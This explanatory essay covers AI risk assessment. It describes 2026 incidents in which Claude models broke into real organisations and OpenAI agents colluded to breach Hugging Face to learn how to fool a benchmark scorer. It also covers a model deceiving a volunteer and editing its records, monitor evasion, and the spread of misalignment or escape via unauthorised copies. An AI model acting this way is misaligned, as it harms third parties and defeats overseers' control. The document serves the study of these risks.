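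One of the nine covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in their software, steal data and encrypt files for ransom. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without AI, there would be about 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year and succeeding in roughly 10% of them. That makes 2,000 attempts and 200 successful attacks a year. Their plausible ranges were 1 to 40 gangs and 75 to 500 attempts per gang, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, though the two numbers are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

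Even the figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates. The first, based on the gang's working hours, was a limit of about 150. Dividing the known successes by the assumed success rate gave 350. The third was 400, the number of attempts needed to get one ransom a month and keep the gang motivated. Murray and colleagues gave most weight to the first. They point out that attackers publish very little about themselves, and that most of it concerns successful attacks.

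Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how increasingly capable AI systems would change the numbers for this type of attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. An assessment based only on capability leaves out the first three. Disagreement about them also grew as the hypothetical AI systems became more capable, while disagreement about the probabilities did not. Part of the difference may be mathematical, since a probability cannot exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit.

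For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts with different backgrounds. Both people and the AI system estimated the ransomware case. The AI system's probabilities were close to the human ones, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine cases. In some of these, AI mainly brought in more attackers or raised the damage per attack, and in others it mainly improved the chance of success. Expected losses fell in the other two cases, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

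The method also treats the factors as independent. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post explaining the method, objected that attacks could soar once one type became very profitable. Defenders would then spend more on security, and the easiest targets would run out. The reader thought it better to ask experts directly for the total damage they expected. The SaferAI team agreed that its calculation captured these reactions poorly, but replied that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. Modelling the links between factors would require even more numbers from the experts. For loss of control, the team is pursuing a more qualitative approach.

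### Forecasts and trials

Another way to estimate a risk is to ask many people for the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

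Most participants had not expected AI to do that until after 2030. Tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. So the condition attached to the 1.5% was met early, although the experts might have answered differently had they known how soon that would be. The forecasts are also not directly comparable with Righetti's, because their death toll is ten times higher and "human-caused" could include laboratory accidents and attacks by states.

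In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters saw the results of a 2025 randomised trial of how access to AI affected people's laboratory skills. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. The formula would give a fivefold increase if the number of attempts stayed the same and every attacker became five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters presumably expected some attackers to gain less than the trial's participants, or other obstacles to stop them.

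Researchers are now trying to measure more of the formula. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of how AI affects attackers below expert level, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Such a trial can improve estimates of the success rate for a particular level of skill, but it cannot show how many people at that level want to attack anyone. Jackson and colleagues' *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to work towards limits on risk itself, with phishing as a case study. Murray and colleagues used the same technique for their nine kinds of attack.

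### Decisions that do not need a precise number

The case for concentrating on capability is strongest when a developer is deciding only whether an AI system needs safeguards. Righetti's AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion using a US government figure for the value of preventing a death. If Righetti's estimate of how often people attempt attacks were 100 times too high, the added harm would still be about 120 deaths, or $1 billion, a year. Safeguards that removed most of that harm for much less than $1 billion a year would be worth having under either estimate. The developer would need to know that capable AI systems could help attackers and that attempts were not extremely rare, but not whether to expect 1 attempt a decade or 10.

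Anthropic's case for giving biological threats priority is of this kind, and the preliminary analysis it cites is Righetti's report.

More burdensome safeguards are harder to justify this way. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, and the median expert puts the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate falls to 0.4% if companies protect their AI systems against jailbreaks and keep the weights private, and suppliers of synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders. Keeping weights private would deprive many legitimate users of models they could run and modify themselves. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many deaths it would prevent, and a hundredfold error in estimating how often people attempt attacks could reverse the answer.

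Murray and colleagues similarly criticize the usual practice of adding safeguards when an AI system passes a capability threshold. Unless someone measures the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tried to close part of this gap with an "uplift model", which uses the results of test teams' attacks on safeguards to estimate how much the safeguards would deter real attackers. Its inputs include threat models as well as tests of the AI system, because an obstacle that would stop an impatient amateur might only delay someone willing to spend a year on the attempt.

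## What harmful intent means when the actor is an AI system

Assessors of misuse know what it means for a person to want to release a virus, even though they find it hard to estimate how many people do. With an AI system, they first have to decide what counts as harmful intent, because "intent" can mean at least four different things.

### Four senses of intent

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent destroys a customer's database. Harm could be the agent's goal, if it wants the customer to suffer, or a means to its goal, if it deletes the data because storing it costs money. The agent could also be reckless, switching off servers to save money after noticing that they might hold a customer's only copy of some data. Or it could make a mistake, switching off the servers because the company's inventory wrongly lists them as unused.

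The customer loses the same data in each case, but the agent would respond differently if the circumstances changed:

| | The data will be lost anyway | Someone warns the agent about the harm | A harmless way to cut the bill appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as an end | No reason to act | Carries on | Still destroys the data |
| Harm as a means | No reason to delete the data | Carries on | May switch to it |
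| Recklessness | Still switches off the servers | May carry on | May switch to it |
| Error | Still switches off the servers | Stops | Sees no need to switch |

A loss-of-control threat model requires an AI system that keeps acting when people try to stop it. The system doesn't have to want harm for its own sake. It could resist shutdown because being switched off would prevent it from finishing almost any task. A reckless system could disable its monitoring software because the software slowed its work. An error is less likely to lead to loss of control, since an agent that is merely mistaken will stop once somebody corrects it. Errors can still do great damage before then, and Shah and colleagues classify them separately, as mistakes.

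Harmful intent, understood as a goal or settled disposition, can include recklessness. A reckless agent chooses a harmful action to achieve its goal, even though the harm itself does not help it. A single careless act would not be enough, because the disposition has to be settled.

### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built a definition of intention on the question in the table's first column. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent, provided that *a′* were guaranteed to cause *o* too. Writing U for how good the result is for the agent, the condition is:

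U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4, so burning it gives him 6 and doing nothing gives him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout anyway, he would do better by doing nothing, which would give him 10, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still give him 0 and he would still burn the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

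The full definition uses expected values to allow for chance, and it covers agents with several reasons for acting. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, when no single reason would be enough. Under the definition, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that together explain the choice. This excludes side effects such as being signed up for the charity's newsletter.

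An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee may have to find beans, operate a machine and resist attempts to switch it off. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen without its effort. An AI system with a harmless goal can therefore intend to resist human control.

Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, where the person wants the result. Their definition does not cover recklessness or what lawyers call indirect intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect of what the person wants. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. An assessor who used this definition alone would miss an AI system that did enormous damage while pursuing another goal.

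Nobody can look up what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places collected the coin and then no longer headed for the end.

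Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice however its environment changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models fit this description only roughly. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

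### Four intrusions by Claude models

Investigators had to explain real harm from two sets of incidents in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did during tests. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had picked out for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

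All four happened in cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company took this to be what they believed. In a longer assessment in early September, Anthropic withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing,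 and to recklessness, meaning that they were willing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed some of the information it saw, and recorded whether it still took the harmful action. These experiments resemble the comparisons in the table of four senses, and their results differed between models.

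Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. It noted that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it about two thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have been mistaken about its permission, but it was also careless, since it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

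An unreleased research model lost access to its assigned target when the target shut down automatically. After a long series of tests, it wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but in reruns from that point it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic allowed the model to abandon the task if the environment had failed. It always did so within four turns of losing its target, which a system that wanted to do harm would be unlikely to do.

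An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but the command to give up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, but it also broke into another organisation's machine and read somebody's personal information.

Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its output described almost everything it encountered as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had described about 1% of it that way.

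If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, stronger evidence should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took the harmful action in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software in 22% of reruns.

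This looks more like recklessness than error or malice. The model did not seek out real victims, and it stopped once the evidence allowed no other interpretation. Until then, it resolved nearly every doubt in favour of finishing the task. Momentum seems to have contributed. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

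Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. These figures are hard to apply to ordinary use because the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that called the situation fake were right this time.

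Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done. The company was investigating its own products, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

An incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August makes concealment harder to dismiss. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes an agent running on Mythos 5 that created false identities and pressed a volunteer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The deception still appears to have served the assigned exercise, but the agent used it against a real person who was obstructing its efforts.

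### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left much clearer signs that they knew their conduct was wrong. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages.

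Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents obtained private database records and code from Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

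The attackers' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored their work. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An attacker could have several motives, but understanding the scorer was the main one for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main one for about 30%.

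The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained their answers. They could have received full marks without attacking anyone. But they attacked Hugging Face deliberately. Many wrote that it was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what an agent did, though one declined to take part and another limited its actions. One agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

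Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer intended the break-in as a means to that end, because it would have had no reason to attack if it had been certain to get the information anyway. Any further harm to Hugging Face was a side effect that the agents mostly disregarded.

The assigned task doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, though. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain the behavior, but the investigation did not cover causes in training.

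Neither set of incidents provides evidence that an AI system wanted to hurt anybody. Both also show that an AI system's stated reasons can prove little. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often, 27% of the time instead of 13%, when a question came with an assurance that its operators would not read the answer. Its explanations also misled another AI system, one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it could not.

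The written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is somewhat more believable when it incriminates them, because an agent looking for an excuse would be unlikely to write that its target was out of scope. But the finding about their main motive depends on that reasoning as interpreted by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

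### Whether propensity could replace intent

If investigators with full transcripts cannot settle what a model intended, perhaps they should instead measure its propensity to do harm. If an AI agent copies a company's database, the company suffers the same loss whatever the agent's reasons. Investigators can also agree more easily on what an agent did than on what it intended. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception.

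Talk of an AI system's intent can also distract from what people did. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that describing this as an AI system going rogue risks obscuring human decisions, such as giving the system flawed tasks and internet access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, was more concerned that agents repeatedly took unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour at several developers suggested to Hobbhahn that it was not a quirk of one company's training.

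Mitchell is right that the incidents needed human mistakes, and propensity is the better starting point for an assessor. But propensity varies with the situation, and a model's rate in one test can be a poor predictor of its rate in another. Anthropic tested its models in a second simulation, where they could finish a task only by probing or breaking the limits of their computing environment. Mythos 5.1, which had taken severely harmful actions in 33% of the hacking exercises, made no attempt to cross those limits. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 27% in the hacking exercises to 70% in the second simulation.

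An assessor has to estimate how a model would behave in situations that nobody has tested, and that often nobody can safely test, such as one in which it could permanently escape human control. Extending a measured rate to such a situation requires a hypothesis about what produces the behaviour. In the first CoinRun experiment, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was the end of the level would have collected the coin at the same rate there, however many times researchers repeated the test. Predicting what the agent would do when the coin moved required a hypothesis about its goal.

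How well a safeguard works also depends on why the model acted. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission and ignored evidence that its target was real, so clearer rules about scope would probably restrain it. They would do much less to restrain a model that used the attack to prevent people from retraining it. If the measured rate of harmful behaviour falls after a new safeguard, the model might have stopped trying, or it might have found a route that the test did not cover.

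Ward and colleagues define a goal behaviourally, as an outcome that a system adjusts its actions to bring about, so an assessor doesn't have to decide whether an AI system has conscious desires. An account of the system's goals, and of how much harm it will accept in pursuing them, can explain its propensities and predict new ones. Such an account can be wrong, so measuring propensities remains the main way to check it.

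### How AI intent differs from human intent as an object of study

In some ways, an AI system's intent is easier to investigate than a person's. Anthropic repeatedly returned its models to the moment before they acted, changed one fact and watched what happened, which a detective cannot do with a suspect. It could also interrupt the models partway through and question them, although their answers changed with the wording of the question.

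Investigators can also partly examine an AI system's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the tool's output suggested that the environment was real, so the model may have had doubts that it never wrote down. But the tool's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic considered the results inconclusive.

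Developers also shape an AI system's dispositions through training, and can experiment with that process. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found more usable, but now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. When it later added a broader set of such tasks to the training of a partly trained version of Mythos 5, the resulting model scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

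Training can also make harmful behavior more likely. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Researchers can compare models trained in different ways, but the equivalent experiment on people's upbringing would be unethical. Even so, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

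Investigators know from long experience what greed, revenge and fear look like in people, and a person's motives usually have a history that others can check. An AI system's written reasoning resembles a person's but may have different causes. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Findings also go out of date quickly, because a new version of a model can have different dispositions from the last. But a finding about one copy of a model may apply to many others.

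The greatest difficulty is that an AI system may behave differently when it suspects a test. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes models that act as if they shared human goals during testing but behave differently in deployment, and models that deliberately underperform when they realise they are being evaluated. Either behaviour could make a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 treated real systems as acceptable targets, and the reason it gave was that they were part of a test.

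Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. A harmful action in a simulation may be evidence of how the model would treat real people, or only of how it behaves when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt. In every simulated hacking exercise where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, the model had first stated that the environment was fake.

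## Why many copies of one AI model do not behave like a population of people

An AI developer may run millions of copies of one model, called instances, each working on its own task or conversation. Among millions of people, somebody almost certainly means harm. If the same were true of millions of instances, assessors of loss of control could assume harmful intent, just as assessors of misuse do.

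The population formula requires many separate chances. People differ in their genes, upbringing and grievances, but instances of a model have the same weights, produced by the same training. The instances differ in their instructions, tools, documents and stored memories, and also by chance, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. If training gave the model a harmful goal, every instance may have it, and if it didn't, running a million instances does not repeat the training that could have produced one.

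### A thousand instances

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances of a model, each with a 1% chance of harmful intent. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one instance has harmful intent is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. If all the instances share one disposition, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have harmful intent and a 99% chance that none do.

| | Independent chances | One shared disposition |
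|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has harmful intent | 99.996% | 1% |
| Expected number with harmful intent | 10 | 10 |
| Most likely number | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of more than 30 | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

The expected number of hostile instances is the same in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at averages would miss the difference. If ten instances among 1,000 are hostile, the other 990 might help to catch them. When all the instances share a disposition, usually none are hostile, but in one case out of a hundred they all are, including the ones that write the security software and review each other's work.

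The 1% also means something different in each column. With independent chances, it is a frequency, like the share of drivers who speed. With a shared disposition, it is the assessor's uncertainty about a single fact. An assessor who examined one instance perfectly would then know about all 1,000, but would learn almost nothing about the other 999 if the chances were independent.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reviews the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer. The UK AI Security Institute ran its evaluation 43 times, and in nine of those runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Every run used the same weights, with the same tendency to overstep in roughly a fifth of attempts at this kind of task. Somebody who watched only one run would probably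 have seen nothing wrong.

### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, describes two extremes of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model is effectively one agent with broadly consistent bad aims that influence most of what it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment is more like a collection of characters, at least one of them misaligned, that different situations bring out. Most misaligned models would fall between the two. As a rough measure of where a model falls, Anthropic suggests the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, but researchers could determine that share only if they understood the model's internal workings perfectly.

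The company has since separated two ideas that this scheme combined. As thezvi paraphrases the August 2026 definitions, misalignment is coherent if it serves some goal or set of preferences, and pervasive if it occurs across such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing. Of the two, pervasiveness matters for counting instances. Pervasive misalignment corresponds to the shared disposition in the table, and context-dependent misalignment is closer to the independent chances.

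Pervasive misalignment may not be visible, because a careful model could have a harmful goal in every instance and still behave well almost everywhere while it waits for a good opportunity. This makes it harder to distinguish from context-dependent misalignment than the definitions suggest. thezvi objects that the triggering context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a context could occur in one in a million inputs and still cover most of the situations in which the model could do serious damage. I think the objection is right about the danger, but the distinction is still useful for working out how more runs change the probability.

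Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes attempts to create misaligned models for research. One such model sometimes behaved unacceptably, but inconsistently across settings, so it seemed to have a general tendency to misbehave rather than a particular goal. Giving another model a coherent hidden goal took heavy-handed training, and the researchers then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily revealing it. These results suggest that small flaws in training are more likely to produce inconsistent misbehaviour than a well-hidden goal that all copies share. However, they come mostly from models weaker than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might hide a goal with less training.

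### Where the objection succeeds

For context-dependent misalignment, large numbers do matter. Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of harmful behaviour in each run, and that the runs are independent. Over ten million runs, the chance of at least one harmful run is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The developer would probably not have anticipated the behaviour. With 10,000 test runs, there would have been a 1% chance of seeing it even once. A 95% chance would have required about three million runs.

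Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found misbehavior at a rate this low. The model was dishonest about its own excessive actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its completions (individual outputs). Ten million completions could still include nearly 20 such cases. Anthropic had no evidence that a hidden goal caused the cases it found.

An assessor usually does not know the chance that a single run will be harmful. Call this chance q. The general form of the calculation is an average over the values that q might have, each weighted by how likely the assessor thinks it is:

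P(at least one harmful run in N) = average of 1 − (1 − q)^N

Both columns of the earlier table are special cases. In the column for independent chances, q is known to be 1%. In the column for a shared disposition, q has a 1% chance of being 1 and a 99% chance of being 0.

Now suppose that an assessor puts a 90% chance on the model being harmless, a 9% chance on context-dependent misalignment with a q of one in a million, and a 1% chance on pervasive misalignment that would make every run harmful. The probability of at least one harmful run is then:

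| Runs | From context-dependent misalignment | From pervasive misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 5.7% | 1% | 6.7% |
| 10 million | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 9% | 1% | 10% |

If the model has a rare fault, extra runs make it more likely to occur at least once, but they do not change the 1%. The total probability also cannot exceed 10%, which is the probability that q is above zero. A similar ceiling applies to people when an assessor is unsure whether anyone would ever want a particular harm.

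Even if q is never exactly zero, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, a harmful plan could take an absurd number of runs to happen by accident. If the plan took ten separate decisions and a harmless model made each of them by accident once in a thousand times, it would complete the plan once in 10^30 runs. A disposition that connects the decisions would make such a plan likely, but the assessor doesn't know whether the model has one. History shows that a few people do want mass killing. The AI incidents of 2026 are good evidence of recklessness, but they do not establish that any model has a disposition to escape human control.

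The runs may not be independent either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found four intrusions by Claude models in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. That average is close to meaningless, because all four happened in misconfigured exercises built by the same outside partner, and most of the other runs never faced those conditions. In the first, narrower search, the rate was one in 47,000.

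Clustering has the same effect here as among people with shared intentions. Suppose the ten million runs came in batches of 1,000, the runs in each batch faced the same situation, and one situation in a million caused harmful behaviour throughout its batch. The chance of any harmful runs would be only 1%, but if any occurred, there would be at least 1,000 of them. A software company creates such a batch when it gives all its agents the same faulty instructions.

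Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but for context-dependent misalignment it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference makes sense because, once a model has run often enough, it is hard to defend the claim that a rare fault probably won't happen. The argument then has to be about how much damage one such fault could do.

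### Whether one harmful run is enough

A single run can delete a database or publish a secret. Loss of control usually takes more than one run, because people can switch off one misbehaving instance and repair what it broke. Suppose a harmful plan needs two consecutive runs, with the second continuing what the first began. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that both runs in a given pair are harmful is one in a trillion. Across ten million runs, the chance of finding such a pair is about 1 in 100,000. If misalignment were pervasive, any two consecutive runs would be enough to carry out the plan.

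Anthropic (2025) relied on a similar distinction in its pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4. It thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions, but might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. The evidence was strong against harms that required long, reliable execution without detection, and weaker against harms from one-off actions. The company was least able to rule out sabotage through leaks of its proprietary information, which was also the route to harm furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

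Pervasive misalignment is also worse because the model can act on it at any time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report points out that a model with a narrow trigger may not encounter it when an especially good opportunity to cause harm arises, whereas a model with harmful goals in every context can use any opportunity. It could also take many small actions that add up, or do something minor in one conversation to make something bigger possible in another. And if its misalignment was active throughout training and survived the developer's attempts to penalise it, the model is more likely to act carefully. A rare form of misalignment that training never triggered might be quite blatant when it appeared.

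The argument is weaker when an action has lasting effects after the run ends. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that an instance trying to finish an ordinary task would get around a security restriction and leave a permanent vulnerability, or set up a copy of itself outside the company's monitoring to avoid a limit on its permissions. Longer runs also weaken the argument, because an agent that works for a week can carry out many steps of a plan without needing a second harmful run.

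People who study these risks disagree about how much rare misalignment matters. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asked whether most existential risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals or from systems that have them only very rarely. RohanS was about 90% confident that current AI systems try to balance what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS also tentatively believed that the tiny minority of remaining inputs could leave the risk above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that consistent unintended goals account for most of the risk. Cotton-Barratt thought rare misalignment mattered mainly because it makes a consistently misaligned world more likely, probably by a factor of less than two, but was not confident about that figure.

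Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. The comparison is uncomfortable but useful, because a person can obey nearly all the time while always wanting to escape. So a model that behaves well on most inputs could still have either kind of misalignment.

### What communication changes

The calculation with two consecutive runs assumed that a harmful instance could not influence the next one. If it can, a fault that starts out rare may become more common.

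Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that the spread of misalignment between instances during deployment is the most plausible way for an AI system to become consistently hostile in the near future. An instance might adopt an ambitious harmful goal in an unusual situation that testing never covered, such as a very ambitious real-world task. It could then pass the goal on through shared code, memory files or the internet. Ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an instance with such a goal can achieve more if other instances work towards it too. More drastically, the instance could start an unauthorised copy inside the company and use it to alter other instances' instructions, or to tamper with the servers that run them.

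This route may demand less of the AI system than deceiving its testers, because the model can be genuinely harmless when they examine it. Redwood Research gives a real example: Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This shows an odd trait becoming common after release, though an embarrassing persona is some way from a plan to take control. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face cited what their peers were doing, which is another reason not to treat communicating instances as independent.

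How far a fault spreads depends on how many other runs each harmful run converts on average. If the average is one half, the ten original cases expected in ten million runs become 20 in total. If the average is two and nobody intervenes, a single original case has about an 80% chance of starting a chain that keeps growing (assuming the number of conversions varies at random around the average). With ten original cases expected, the chance that at least one chain keeps growing is over 99.9%, and such a chain would turn a one-in-a-million fault into something close to pervasive misalignment.

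"Nobody intervenes" is a big assumption. Anthropic argues that instances of Mythos Preview could share complicated plans only through text, most of which automated monitors or employees would see. If unusual information spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. The first attempt to spread might also fail and reveal the problem. Anthropic recognises that detection helps mainly against attacks that take days or do reversible damage, and that instances might find unmonitored channels.

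Redwood Research largely agreed with that assessment for Mythos Preview, because the model was too poor at stealthy long-term planning. It expects this limitation to disappear soon, and it doubts two other reasons for reassurance. The first is that earlier models failed to spread misalignment, which is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. The second is that clumsy early attempts would serve as a warning. Misaligned instances without a good opportunity might not try at all, in which case the first attempts would come when they were most likely to work. Both doubts seem fair to me, and the second applies in many cases where people are reassured by an absence of incidents.

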